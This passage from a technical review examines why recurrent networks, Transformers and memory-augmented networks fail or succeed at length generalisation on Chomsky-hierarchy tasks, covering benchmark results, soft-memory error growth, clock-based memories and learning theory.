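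The equations may be part of the trouble. The paper's example is −($z$−2)·(4−3·(−2)) = 0, with the answer 1. But the second factor is 10, which is 0 modulo 5, so every value of $z$ solves the equation. If the test contains many equations like this, no network can get close to 100%. The scores are also further above chance than the paper suggests. Delétang and colleagues group this task with those on which guessing earns 50%, but the answer is one of five numbers, so guessing earns 20%. *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE* (2026), a study of Transformers that reuses the benchmark, gives the 20% figure.

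Long multiplication takes more steps than any of these networks had, and the digit-by-digit methods for square roots include multiplications. Some networks made mistakes on square roots even at the training lengths, so poor length generalisation only partly explains their low scores on that task.

On Bucket Sort, the LSTM beat both the Stack-RNN and the Tape-RNN, which have external memory. To sort a string over five symbols, a network only needs to count how often each symbol occurs, not remember their order. LSTM cells can count, but the Stack-RNN and Tape-RNN have no built-in counters and must build them from a memory designed to keep symbols in order. When Delétang and colleagues added a stack to the LSTM, it scored 99.2%, almost the same as without one.

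Missing Duplicate has a shortcut, which He and Wu point out. A string written twice contains an even number of 1s, so the hidden symbol is 1 if the number of visible 1s is odd and 0 if it is even. For example, 1001 10_1 has four visible 1s, so the hidden symbol is 0. A two-state finite automaton can therefore solve this task, although the benchmark classes it as context-sensitive. The RNN, LSTM and Stack-RNN all learned parity perfectly on Parity Check but scored 52% to 55% here, so they had enough memory to use the shortcut but did not find it in training.

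The shortcut also means that the Tape-RNN's 100% does not show that it compared the two copies. Delétang and colleagues were surprised that a network with DuSell and Chiang's nondeterministic stack also scored 100%, even after they cut its stack to a single cell. They suggest that it used that cell as a compact extra memory. Computing parity is a simpler explanation, since it needs only one bit of memory.

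### Inside the trained networks

Delétang and colleagues examined the hidden states and memory of some successful networks to see whether they had learned the right algorithm.

On Parity Check, the RNN's hidden states formed four clusters, although two states are enough. Each cluster corresponded to a combination of the result so far and the last symbol. Delétang and colleagues attribute this to the network also tracking the parity of the other letter. Another likely reason is that a simple RNN adds the effects of its old state and the new symbol, and a single unit cannot compute parity from a sum. The general construction for turning an automaton into a simple RNN also needs four units here. The Stack-RNN had the same four clusters and never pushed anything onto its stack.

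On Reverse String, the Stack-RNN pushed at every symbol until the first blank and then popped until the end. Delétang and colleagues observed this on a string of 100 symbols, more than twice as long as any in training. The controller's state depended almost entirely on the last symbol it had read, so nearly all of the network's memory was in the stack.

On bracketed arithmetic, the Stack-RNN pushed its latest result at an opening bracket, left the stack unchanged at numbers and operators, and popped at a closing bracket. The table traces such a machine on 3−(1+(4−2)). A correct machine must also store the operator to apply to the bracket's value.

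| Input | Action | Stack afterwards, top first | Current result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 − | none | empty | 3 |
| ( | push | 3− | |
| 1 + | none | 3− | 1 |
| ( | push | 1+, 3− | |
| 4 − 2 | none | 1+, 3− | 2 |
| ) | pop | 3− | 1+2 = 3 |
| ) | pop | empty | 3−3 = 0 |

The Stack-RNN scored 96.1%, so about one answer in 25 was still wrong. Delétang and colleagues attribute such losses to small numerical errors in the states and the memory, which add up over long strings.

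On Bucket Sort, the Stack-RNN used its soft actions to build counters. It mixed push with no-op to raise one count while keeping the others, then mixed pop with no-op to count down as it wrote the answer. Near the end it mostly used no-op, because it had learned that the rest of the answer consists of the highest digit. Like the Tape-RNN's one-step copy, this method relies on an action that no exact machine could perform.

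The best Transformer on Cycle Navigation, which scored 61.9%, also used a counting strategy. Its attention averages over the whole string, so it computes the share of each kind of move, not the number. One extra move changes that share by 1/40 in a string of 40 symbols but only by 1/500 in a string of 500, so the five possible answers become harder to tell apart as strings grow longer.

### The best run and the typical run

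The best result from many runs is a poor guide to what a single training run will produce. The paper's appendix also gives averages over random starts, and the gap between the average and the best result is largest for the Tape-RNN.

| Network | Tasks on which the best run reached 90% | Tasks on which the average reached 90% |
|---|---|---|
| RNN | 4 | 4 |
| LSTM | 5 | 4 |
| Stack-RNN | 7 | 6 |
| Tape-RNN | 11 | 6 |
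| Transformer | 2 | 0 |

On average, the Tape-RNN solved the four regular tasks, as well as Reverse String (90.7%) and Duplicate String (90.0%). On Binary Addition it averaged 74.3%, with a standard deviation of 10.6 points. Two perfect networks among the ten starts would have made the standard deviation larger, so at most one start reached the 100% in the main table. On Missing Duplicate it averaged 66.1%, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, which is about what three perfect starts and seven near guessing would give.

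On tasks where a stack is enough, the Stack-RNN was more reliable than the Tape-RNN. It averaged 93.8% on Stack Manipulation, against 66.9% for the Tape-RNN, and 75.8% on bracketed arithmetic, against 60.9%.

Using an LSTM, a stronger controller, with the stack lowered the best network's score on bracketed arithmetic from 96.1% to 61.0%. Delétang and colleagues suspect that the LSTM's ability to count interferes, because its state can keep taking new values instead of staying within a small set that works well with the stack.

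### How much the hierarchy explains

The conclusion that memory decides which level a network can reach rests on only fifteen tasks, of which four are regular, four deterministic context-free and seven context-sensitive. The Tape-RNN solved four of the context-sensitive tasks, but one of them, Missing Duplicate, does not need a tape. The other three, Duplicate String, Odds First and Binary Addition, all require the network to go back to the start of a stored string, and for duplication, at least, the designers had built in a jump of the right length. None of the fifteen tasks requires a nondeterministic stack.

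In one result that goes against the hierarchy, the nondeterministic stack scored only 62.4% on Reverse String and 59.2% on Stack Manipulation, although it can represent more than the Stack-RNN's averaging stack. DuSell and Chiang's networks had done well on similar languages at lengths near those in training. Delétang and colleagues blame the large number of actions, and they did not use the unnormalised weights that had made DuSell and Chiang's later version easier to train. They also had to cut the batches from 128 strings to 16 to fit the network in processor memory. The low scores therefore reflect the difficulty of training more than the limits of what the stack can represent.

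Scores also depend on the training procedure. He and Wu, whose own machine solved nine of the tasks, retrained LSTMs with 256 units and averaged three runs. Their LSTMs got 100% on Missing Duplicate, where the best of Delétang and colleagues' 30 LSTMs got 54.3%. On Cycle Navigation, a regular task, He and Wu's LSTMs got 50.2%, although all three had learned the task at the training lengths, while Delétang and colleagues' LSTMs averaged 90.0% and the best reached 100%. Both sets of LSTMs failed in much the same way on Reverse String and Duplicate String, which need a stack or a tape.

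Delétang and colleagues also changed the output format, so that each network received its own previous output symbol instead of a blank. With this change, the recurrent networks kept roughly the same scores, apart from the Stack-RNN on Bucket Sort, which fell from 78.1% to 52.8%. The Transformer rose from 52.8%, close to chance, to 100% on Duplicate String, a context-sensitive task.

In the largest side experiment, Delétang and colleagues trained 6,750 Transformers with 5 to 25 layers for 100,000, 1 million or 10 million steps to test whether more training or a bigger network helps. No combination scored above 52.0% on Parity Check or 61.6% on Reverse String. They conclude that the Chomsky hierarchy puts a hard limit on what scaling can achieve. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because all the extra data had at most 40 symbols per string and the networks used only one way of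 encoding positions.

*Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* tested no string longer than 500 symbols and did not extract automata from its networks, so it does not claim that any network works at every length. It also acknowledges that a simple network might solve some task high in the hierarchy, and that a strong one might fail an easy task. When a network failed, the paper showed only that training did not find suitable weights, not that none exist.

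### Training networks as recognisers

The Chomsky hierarchy ranks machines that accept or reject strings, so Butoi and colleagues changed the experiment to have networks do the same. Their benchmark, FLaRe (Formal Language Recognition), contains 18 languages: seven regular, three deterministic context-free, one that needs a nondeterministic stack, and seven context-sensitive. Many are yes-or-no versions of the fifteen tasks. For addition, a network should accept 011+11=1001 and reject 011+11=1000.

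Their method needs just two programs for each language, one to draw strings from it and one to check whether a string belongs to it. Half of the examples belong to the language. For the other half, the method either draws a random string or takes a correct string and randomly inserts, deletes or replaces a few symbols. It discards any result that happens to belong to the language. The edits matter because random strings are often so unlike correct ones that they are easy to reject.

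Butoi and colleagues trained RNNs, LSTMs and Transformers, each with five layers and about 64,000 weights, on 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols, and tested them on strings of up to 500. Since a yes-or-no answer gives little feedback, they also tried extra training targets. The full loss is

$$L = L_R + \lambda_{LM}\,L_{LM} + \lambda_{NS}\,L_{NS},$$

where $L_R$ scores the yes-or-no answer, $L_{LM}$ scores predictions of the next symbol, and $L_{NS}$ scores predictions of which symbols may come next. The weights $\lambda$ set how much the extra targets count. No combination was consistently best, and the yes-or-no answer alone won most often.

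They ran every experiment in two ways. In the first, the strings used to choose the final network had up to 40 symbols, so only the architecture and the training favoured one way of continuing to longer strings over another. In the second, these strings had up to 80 symbols, which helps to select a network that generalises. The table gives, in per cent, the average accuracy over ten runs of the first kind, with the best choice of targets, and the best accuracy among 40 runs of the second kind.

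| Language | RNN | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even Pairs | 60 / 100 | 83 / 100 | 99 / 100 |
| Parity | 71 / 100 | 90 / 100 | 56 / 60 |
| Cycle Navigation | 93 / 93 | 90 / 93 | 84 / 93 |
| Two kinds of bracket, at most three deep | 95 / 100 | 91 / 98 | 70 / 82 |
| Majority (more 1s than 0s) | 90 / 95 | 95 / 100 | 97 / 100 |
| Marked Reversal (001#100) | 70 / 95 | 74 / 95 | 64 / 87 |
| Marked Copy (001#001) | 76 / 95 | 69 / 95 | 63 / 86 |
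| Binary Addition | 74 / 92 | 74 / 92 | 64 / 88 |
| Bucket Sort | 84 / 96 | 69 / 83 | 63 / 88 |

Perfect scores occurred only on regular languages and on Majority, which a single counter can recognise. The networks without external memory in Delétang and colleagues' main comparison also solved only regular tasks, except for Bucket Sort, which the LSTM and the Transformer solved.

A network could get about 96% on Marked Reversal by checking only the format and the lengths of the two halves, without comparing any letters, so a score of 95% does not show that an RNN nearly learned to reverse strings. About a quarter of all the examples are edited strings. Inserting or deleting a symbol makes the halves unequal in length, which a network can detect by counting. Only replacing a 0 with a 1, or a 1 with a 0, leaves the format and lengths intact, and this happens in roughly 3% to 4% of all examples.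 Most of the RNNs, LSTMs and Transformers had the same accuracy on their training strings, about 97%.

Butoi and colleagues found the same kind of error on two other languages. On Cycle Navigation, the networks had trouble with strings that had the right format but the wrong final position. On Binary Addition, the RNN and LSTM made errors only on well-formed sums with an incorrect result. Delétang and colleagues count a task as solved at 90%, which would therefore be far too low a threshold for these scores.

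Even Pairs and Parity ask the same yes-or-no question in both benchmarks, so recognition cannot explain why their results differ. On Even Pairs, every RNN of Delétang and colleagues scored 100%, and their Transformers averaged 68%. In Butoi and colleagues' experiments, Transformers did better than RNNs, which learned the language only when they were also trained to predict which symbols may come next. Delétang and colleagues trained their networks on 128 million fresh strings, whereas Butoi and colleagues reused the same 10,000 strings. Butoi and colleagues also used several layers, dropout and a different activation function, which they suspect helped their RNNs on other languages.

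Recognition removes the parity shortcut in Missing Duplicate. A recogniser also receives strings whose two halves differ, and parity cannot detect all of these, so the network has to compare the halves. The best RNN scored 95% on this version and the best LSTM 94%. Butoi and colleagues trained no network with a stack or a tape, so their benchmark does not yet test whether external memory would raise these scores to 100%.

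## Why errors grow with length

A network can be right on strings of 40 symbols and wrong on strings of 400 for two main reasons. A soft memory makes a small error at every step, and the errors add up. Long strings can also produce values inside the network that never occurred in training.

### Blur that compounds

Suppose a network with a soft stack reverses a string, and at each step its controller puts 0.99 on the right action and 0.01 on the wrong one. If 100 symbols arrive after a given symbol, the network must push 100 times and pop 100 times before that symbol is back on top. The share of it that followed the intended path all the way is

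$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13.$$

The table gives this share for other depths and for more decisive controllers.

| Symbols pushed on top | Actions | 0.99 per action | 0.999 | 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| 40 | 80 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 400 | 800 | 0.0003 | 0.45 | 0.92 |

A controller that gives the right action a weight of 0.999 keeps at least 92% of every symbol in a 40-symbol string, so it makes few mistakes in training. On a 400-symbol string, the same controller keeps less than half of the first symbol. Errors appear first near the end of the answer, where the network outputs the symbols it stored earliest.

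Some errors cancel. A wrong pop during the pushes leaves the stack two places too low, and a wrong push during the pops corrects this. If each correct action has weight 0.99, such cancellations raise the right symbol's share after 100 pushes and 100 pops from 0.13 to about 0.31. But the symbols two places before and after it in the string get about 0.22 each, so on a binary string they together outweigh the right symbol whenever both differ from it.

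Once the loss on short strings is close to zero, training does little to push the controller's action weights closer to 0 or 1. With two actions, the weight on the correct one is $p = 1/(1+e^{-g})$, where $g$ is the gap between their scores. Raising $p$ from 0.99 to 0.9999 requires doubling the gap from 4.6 to 9.2. Over that range, the derivative of $p$ with respect to $g$, $p(1-p)$, falls a hundredfold, and the gradient shrinks with it. This fits the finding by Jayram and colleagues that networks with perfect scores at three times the training length needed much more training to work at 1,000 symbols.

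Rounding the controller's choices at test time removes the blur, as it did for Joulin and Mikolov's Stack-RNN, provided the right action always has the largest weight. The Neural Turing Machine's sharpening step similarly reduces blur in a head's position.

### Restoring the memory after every step

A soft stack can stay accurate at any length if the network corrects it after every move. Stogin, Mali and Giles (2020), in *A provably stable neural network Turing Machine*, prove this for a stack whose cells hold vectors of 0s and 1s. Each move mixes a push, a pop and no change, and then passes every number through a steep sigmoid:

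$$V_i = p_+K_{i-1} + p_-K_{i+1} + (1-p_+-p_-)K_i, \qquad K_i \to \frac{1}{1+e^{-H(V_i - 1/2)}}.$$

Here $K_i$ is cell $i$ of the stack, $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the weights on push and pop, and $H$ sets how steep the sigmoid is. For the top cell, the symbol being pushed replaces $K_{i-1}$.

The proof bounds the error after one move. Suppose that every number on the stack, the symbol being pushed and the two weights are within $\epsilon$ of their exact values. The mixture $V_i$ is then off by at most $7\epsilon$, with $2\epsilon$ from the push term, $2\epsilon$ from the pop term and $3\epsilon$ from the term for no change. If $7\epsilon$ is below one half, every number is still on the correct side of 1/2, and a steep enough sigmoid brings it back to within $\epsilon$ of 0 or 1. The next move then starts within the same error bound. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, a steepness of $H = 11$ is enough, because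 the sigmoid turns 0.93 into 0.991.

In the example with 0.99 on the right action, a stored 1 with 0s around it would settle at about 0.995 and stay there no matter how many moves followed. Stogin and colleagues extend the construction to a whole network that can simulate any pushdown automaton, and to one that can simulate any Turing machine step for step. *Turing Completeness of Bounded-Precision Recurrent Neural Networks* (Chung and Siegelmann, 2021) proves that 54 neurons of fixed precision can simulate a universal Turing machine if the network can add neurons to its memory as needed. So limited precision alone does not prevent a network from working at every length, provided its memory can grow.

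These results are about what weights can do. Stogin and colleagues set their weights by hand, including those for balanced brackets, without any training. The sigmoid that protects the memory would probably make training harder because it is almost flat near 0 and 1. In the example, a small change in a stored number changes the next value by only about a twentieth as much. Errors therefore die out, but gradients shrink by the same factor at every step back in time.

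### Stack networks beyond 80 symbols

Trained stacks have no such protection. In *Exploring Learnability in Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks*, Das and Mali (2024) trained LSTMs and networks with averaging or nondeterministic stacks to predict the next symbol in strings from seven non-context-free languages. The training strings had 40 to 80 symbols, and the test strings had up to 400. The table gives the percentage of symbols that the best of ten runs predicted correctly on three of these languages.

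| Language | Network | 40–100 symbols | 100–200 | 200–400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a^nb^nc^n$ | LSTM | 98 | 87 | 75 |
| | Averaging stack | 99 | 94 | 81 |
| | Nondeterministic stack | 98 | 94 | 85 |
| $w\#w^R\#w$ | LSTM | 76 | 49 | 48 |
| | Averaging stack | 79 | 48 | 48 |
| | Nondeterministic stack | 82 | 75 | 67 |
| $w\#w$ | LSTM | 65 | 49 | 43 |
| | Averaging stack | 68 | 42 | 43 |
| | Nondeterministic stack | 73 | 50 | 32 |

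No network can predict the random first copy of $w$ better than chance, so the best possible scores are about 83% on $w\#w^R\#w$ and 75% on $w\#w$. On the shortest strings, the nondeterministic stack came within two percentage points of both limits. On longer strings, its accuracy on $w\#w^R\#w$ fell but stayed well above that of the other networks. On $w\#w$, it lost its lead and ended up behind them.

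The perplexities show that the networks were confidently wrong on long strings, not merely unsure. On $a^nb^nc^n$, the LSTM had a perplexity of 1.04 on strings of the training lengths and 1,772 on strings of 200 to 400 symbols. Guessing evenly among the three letters and the end of the string would give a perplexity of 4, so the LSTM must often have given almost no probability to the symbol that came next.

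Das and Mali recommend training only part of the network, because some partly trained networks kept their accuracy on long strings. When they trained only the output layer, four of five networks scored 96%, 98% and 99% on $a^nb^nc^n$ as the strings got longer. But a network can get the same scores by always predicting that the next letter will match the current one. That prediction is wrong only at the end of each block, or three times per string, so the error rate falls from 4% at 70 symbols to 1% at 300. On $w\#w$ the same networks' accuracy was also steady, but at 50%. An averaging stack with only its memory weights trained supports the recommendation better, if the results are labeled correctly. It kept 97% on the longest $a^nb^nc^n$ strings, but the nondeterministic stack trained in the same way fell to 72%. The labels are in doubt because the paper sometimes describes the averaging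 stack's memory as frozen.

Das and Mali's theory does not settle the matter either. They call a network stable if it matches the right automaton at every length, and conclude that any other network ends up guessing at random. But a network that got one symbol in ten wrong at every length would be unstable by this definition and still do far better than chance.

### Values that short strings never produce

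Blur makes a stored symbol fainter, but that does not easily explain why a network becomes confidently wrong. He and Wu look at the quantities a network reads when it chooses its next action. They call a quantity a coordinate if it keeps taking new values as inputs get longer, as a position, a count or an elapsed time does. A coincidence records only whether two things match, so it has the same two possible values at every length.

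A network can learn to reverse a string in either of two ways. One is to store the $k$-th symbol under the label $k$ and look up the labels in reverse order. If the network trains on strings of up to 40 symbols, it never encounters the label 41, so training doesn't determine what it does with that label. The other way uses a clock, a counter whose value the network never receives as input. The network moves the clock forward for each symbol it reads and back for each symbol it writes, and retrieves the symbol it stored when the clock last had a certain reading. The table traces this for the string 100.

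| Symbol read | Clock | Looks up the record made at | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | |
| 0 | 2 | | |
| 0 | 3 | | |
| blank | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| blank | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| blank | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The learner always looks for the record one clock value ahead of the current one, skipping records made while answering. Its next action depends on whether it is reading the input or answering, on the current symbol, and on the symbol it finds. These combine into eight situations, all of which occur in strings of length two. A string of length 500 takes the clock to new values but creates no new situations.

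He and Wu turn this into a theorem with two parts:

1. If a learner reads a coordinate while it answers, then for every training length $N$ there is another learner that behaves identically on all inputs up to $N$ and answers differently on some longer one.
2. If a learner has finitely many states and kinds of record, and otherwise reads only the current symbol and coincidences, then there is a length $N_{\text{teach}}$ such that every learner of this kind that is correct up to $N_{\text{teach}}$ is correct on every input its memory can hold.

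We prove the first part by changing the original learner's answer only where the coordinate has a value that no input up to length $N$ produces. For the second part, a learner with $S$ possible situations and $A$ possible actions is one of at most $A^S$ decision tables. Each wrong table makes its first mistake at some length, and $N_{\text{teach}}$ is the greatest of these finitely many lengths.

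The training strings don't determine how a network behaves on longer inputs, although gradient descent could still find a solution that works on them. This explanation fits some failures in earlier experiments, such as the Neural Turing Machine misplacing end markers when the number of repeats was outside the training range.

The second part guarantees that a sufficient length exists but does not say what it is, and it can be large. He and Wu prove that a controller with more states than the task needs can use the extra ones to count the input symbols and change its answers beyond a certain count. Reversal needs two controller states, so a controller with 100 states can reverse every string of up to 48 symbols and fail on one with 49. The more states a controller has, the longer the strings needed to rule out such behaviour.

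### A memory made of cycles

Any real clock has a limited number of readings. He and Wu build each clock from several small rings that advance together, with 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 positions. At step 17 the rings stand at 1, 2, 2, 3 and 6, the remainders when 17 is divided by each ring's size. No two sizes share a factor, so the combination repeats only after $2 \cdot 3 \cdot 5 \cdot 7 \cdot 11 = 2{,}310$ steps, although the rings have only 28 positions in total.

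As long as the readings that the machine compares are less than 2,310 apart, it runs exactly as it would with unlimited clocks. Beyond that it can find the wrong record. For reversal with clocks of $L$ readings, the first $L$ answers are right and each later one copies an unrelated symbol, which is correct half the time on random bits. The predicted accuracy on a string of length $n > L$ is

$$\frac{L + \tfrac12(n-L)}{n},$$

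or 75% when the string is twice as long as the clock's range. Since the controller never sees the readings, the experimenters can replace the rings with larger ones after training.

Rings can also drift. He and Wu simulated each ring as a circle of neurons with a bump of activity whose position gives the reading. When the bump could rest only at fixed places, no ring slipped in 32,000 steps, even with considerable noise. When it could rest anywhere, the rings slipped at 0.5% of steps even without noise, because the small error in each move carried over to the next. The fixed resting places have the same effect as the steep sigmoid in Stogin and colleagues' stack.

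### From 40 symbols to 500, and from five to a million

The trained machine has three clocks and a controller with 256 gated recurrent units. At each step, the controller moves the clocks, and then 36 heads each compare one clock's current reading with one clock's past readings. The controller uses the results to update its state, then stores a record of 16 numbers.

At the start of training, each clock is a soft distribution over readings and each search returns a weighted average of records, so that gradients can pass through. The experimenters gradually harden both until the machine's moves and searches are exact. They also add noise to the controller's state, which pushes it toward a few distinct values. All tests use the fully hardened machine.

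He and Wu trained it on the fifteen benchmark tasks with strings of up to 40 symbols, using three random seeds per task. They restarted a run up to five times if it did not reach 99% at lengths 31 to 40. Of the 45 runs, 30 fitted the training lengths, and 27 of these also averaged at least 99% on strings of 41 to 500 symbols. Under the same training procedure, 19 LSTM runs fitted and 12 extrapolated, while 19 Transformer runs fitted and none extrapolated.

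Two of the three runs that fell short of the threshold missed it narrowly and made similarly few errors at every length. The third run's accuracy, on Cycle Navigation, fell steadily from 96% on strings of 41 to 90 symbols to 50% on strings of 441 to 490. In this task the network only has to track its current position on a ring of five, which doesn't require a clock. The theorem assumes a controller with finitely many states, but the trained controller's state is continuous, and in this run it apparently drifted.

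The machine solved nine tasks: three of the four regular ones, Stack Manipulation, Reverse String, Duplicate String, Missing Duplicate, Odds First and Binary Addition. In every reversal run, a clock moved forward during the input and backward during the answer, as in the table above.

He and Wu retrained the machine on much shorter strings to find out how much training it needs to learn the rules. They also wrote a correct program for each task by hand and measured the string length beyond which no new situations arise. The other columns show how many of the three runs extrapolated.

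| Task | No new situations after length | Trained up to 3 | Up to 5 | Up to 10 | Up to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse String | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Duplicate String | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Stack Manipulation | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Odds First | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Binary Addition | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Modular Arithmetic (Simple) | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

All 72 runs fitted their training strings, but the 21 runs whose strings were too short to contain every situation all failed to extrapolate. Longer strings did not guarantee extrapolation, because a machine can fit them with a different program. For example, the addition machines trained on strings of up to ten symbols got all 256 sums of two 100-bit numbers wrong. They made few mistakes in the lowest bits, but beyond the twentieth bit their accuracy was close to chance. After training on strings of up to 20 symbols, they got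 at least 99% of such sums entirely right.

The reversal machines trained on at most five symbols generalized to the longest inputs. He and Wu gave them clocks with rings of 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23 positions, which together allow 1,062,347 readings, and all three reversed a random string of a million symbols without an error. With smaller rings, reversal accuracy beyond the clock's range was within 0.27 percentage points of the predicted curve on average. One machine trained on up to ten symbols compared readings three times as far apart as the string was long, so the million symbols exceeded its range and it got 346 answers wrong. With unlimited clocks it made no mistakes.

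### What happens when the controller can read more

He and Wu also tested two versions that broke their own rule. In one, the clocks and searches stayed soft, even at test time. In the other, the clocks were exact, but the controller also received the current step number divided by 40. All 30 runs fitted the training lengths. The table gives the range of accuracies, in per cent, on strings of 500 symbols.

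| Task | Soft clocks | Exact clocks and step number |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse String | 51–71 | 100 |
| Duplicate String | 50–53 | 100 |
| Stack Manipulation | 58–62 | 100 |
| Binary Addition | 48–49 | 95–99.7 |
| Modular Arithmetic (Simple) | 99–100 | 29–67 |

With soft clocks, scores on every task that needs memory fell to between 48% and 71%, while arithmetic without brackets, which needs none, stayed almost perfect. He and Wu attribute the drop to the soft match, which is stronger for nearer readings and so gives the controller a measure of distance, which is a coordinate. Compounding blur would produce the same drop, because a soft clock also spreads over more readings with every move, so the experiment does not separate the two causes.

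The step number hurt accuracy only where the controller used it. He and Wu shifted the step number by up to 460 on short strings and counted how many answers changed. On reversal, duplication and stack manipulation, at most 0.05% changed, and these machines were perfect at length 500. On arithmetic without brackets, 33% to 55% changed, and these machines failed at that length. The test uses only strings of the training lengths, so it can give warning of failure on longer ones. It is less reliable when few answers change. One arithmetic machine, whose controller received clock readings instead of the step number, changed only 1.6% of its answers under a similar shift but scored 79% at length 500.

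### How much the machine had to learn

The designers built the memory by hand, including the exact search for the latest match and the reset to zero, and the network learned only how to use it. He and Wu stress that no LSTM or Transformer succeeds on reversal, duplication, stack manipulation, Odds First or addition. The best Tape-RNN of Delétang and colleagues also scored 100% on all five tasks, and its memory had a built-in jump of the right length.

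The two benchmarks also define success differently. He and Wu require an average accuracy of 99% over three seeds, while Delétang and colleagues required 90% from the best run. At a 99% threshold, the best Tape-RNNs would have solved ten tasks instead of eleven, still one more than the machine with clocks. But Delétang and colleagues picked each of those Tape-RNNs from at least 30 networks by accuracy on the long strings, whereas He and Wu chose among their runs by accuracy at the training lengths. He and Wu's result is therefore better evidence of what a typical training run finds.

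Three clocks are not enough for sorting, multiplication or square roots. Sorting five kinds of symbol takes four counts, each with its own clock. With a fourth clock, one of three runs sorted every test string correctly. He and Wu know of no program that multiplies or takes square roots at one step per symbol. The machine needs more time to multiply. With about $n^2/2$ extra steps, a hand-built controller multiplied correctly at every length tested, up to 100, but without them it scored at most 52%.

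The failure on bracketed arithmetic comes from training, since a single clock that tracks bracket depth is enough to solve the task. A hand-written program worked on strings of 1,000 symbols, but the trained machines reached at most 93% accuracy at the training lengths and 29% on longer strings. At the training lengths, two of the three machines did almost as well with the memory removed, scoring 83% and 84% instead of 90%. They had mostly stored the short strings in the controller's 256 units and hardly used the clocks.

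## What the training signal can teach

A small LSTM can implement an exact counter or one that leaks slightly on every symbol, and both fit short strings. The training examples and the loss influence which one it learns, so changing the examples or the loss can affect length generalisation as much as a better memory does.

### The limits of input and output examples

E. Mark Gold's 1967 paper describes a learner that receives examples of an unknown function one at a time, each an input with its correct output, and names a program after every example. Every input eventually appears. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, every program it names computes the function correctly, though it need not know when it has reached that point. Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Recursive Functions*, survey four decades of variants of this model. Papazov and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Algorithms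 in the Limit*, restate Gold's theorem that no single learner can succeed on every function that a computer can compute for all inputs.

If such a learner existed, we could construct a computable function that it fails to identify. The learner receives the function's outputs for the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each stage, we search for a number of further zeros after which the learner's program, run on the next input, halts with a prediction. We run the programs for different numbers of zeros in parallel, so that one that never halts does not block the search. Such a number exists, because the function that is 0 from here on is computable and the learner has to identify it. We give the learner that many zeros, then an output that differs from the prediction, and repeat the search. The resulting function is computable, since this procedure computes it, yet the learner's programs are wrong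 about it infinitely often.

The argument needs functions that may take arbitrarily long to compute. Papazov and Flammarion prove that input and output examples are enough to learn any class with a suitable limit on running time, such as the functions computable in polynomial time. A learner can list programs together with time limits and always choose the first one that fits all the examples so far. Every task in Delétang and colleagues' benchmark has a polynomial-time solution, so Gold's theorem does not explain why networks fail on them. This search is impractically slow, though, and gradient descent does not work this way.

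Papazov and Flammarion prove that, even without a time limit, a learner can identify every computable function if each example comes with either a rough upper bound on the number of steps or a record of the visible part of the computation.

### Charging for the size of the network

Another way to change the signal is to keep the examples and change the objective. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, minimise

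$$|G| + |D:G|,$$

where $|G|$ is the number of bits needed to write down the network and $|D:G|$ the number needed to write down the training data with the network's help. The second term is the usual cross-entropy loss. The first makes memorising expensive, because a network that stores individual strings needs more units or more elaborate weights.

Each weight is written as a fraction and coded as a sign, a numerator and a denominator. The sign takes one bit, and a whole number with $d$ binary digits takes $2d+1$ bits. The weight 1/10 takes 13 bits, while 0.02234, which is 1117/50000, takes 57. The usual penalties on weights, L1 (the sum of their absolute values) and L2 (the sum of their squares), are lower for 0.02234 because it is smaller.

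Description length jumps when a fraction changes, so gradient descent cannot minimise it. Lan and colleagues used a genetic algorithm that kept a population of 125,000 networks. Over 25,000 generations, it altered the better networks and discarded the worse ones. It could add or remove units and connections as well as change weights. For the counting languages, they trained on 500 strings with $n$ up to 22 and tested on the next thousand or so values of $n$. The table compares the results with the best of 84 configurations of ordinary recurrent networks. Scores are the percentage of predictable symbols that the network got right. Both columns show the run that scored best on the test strings.

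| Task | Minimum description length | Ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|
| $a^nb^n$ | 100 | 99.8 |
| $a^nb^nc^n$ | 100 | 99.8 |
| $a^nb^nc^nd^n$ | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| $a^nb^{2n}$ | 100 | 99.9 |
| $a^nb^mc^{n+m}$ | 100 | 98.9 |
| Binary addition, digits in pairs | 100 | 79.4 |

The gap on the first four languages is wider than it looks. A network that always predicted a repeat of the current letter would make one error in 524 predictable symbols on $a^nb^n$ with $n$ averaging 523, and so score 99.8%. The same calculation gives 99.8%, 99.8% and 99.9% for the next three rows. These are exactly the scores of the ordinary networks, so those networks may not have counted at all at these lengths. Repeating the current letter could also account for some of Das and Mali's scores.

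The networks found by the search are small enough to check by hand. The one for $a^nb^n$ has a single hidden unit, which gains 2 on each *a* and loses 1 at every step, so it rises by exactly 1 on an *a* and falls by 1 on a *b*. Lan and colleagues followed the value of every unit through a string and proved that the network's probabilities are correct to within $10^{-6}$ for every $n$. They proved a similar result for addition, where one unit sums the two digits and the carry, and another halves the sum and rounds down to get the next carry.

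The search for a network with the shortest description length failed on Dyck-2, which needs a stack. Lan and colleagues built a stack network by hand, storing the open brackets as the base-3 digits of one whole number. Its description length was 147,804 bits, against 148,497 for the best network the search found using 20,000 training strings. The exact network therefore scored better on the objective, but the search didn't find it. They suggest that a partial stack may be no use, in which case small improvements would never lead to a complete one.

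### Where the usual loss leads

*Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) tested whether the usual loss would favour an exact counter if training reached one. Lan, Chemla and Katzir set the weights of a three-cell LSTM by hand so that one cell held the number of *a*s minus the number of *b*s. This network handled every $a^nb^n$ up to $n = 1{,}500$. They then trained 3,360 LSTMs of the same size under different settings, on strings with $n$ up to 21, and chose the one with the lowest loss on strings with $n$ from 22 to 71. The chosen network was correct up to $n = 72$, but at $n = 73$ it began to accept $a^nb^{n-1}$, just beyond the lengths used to train and select it.

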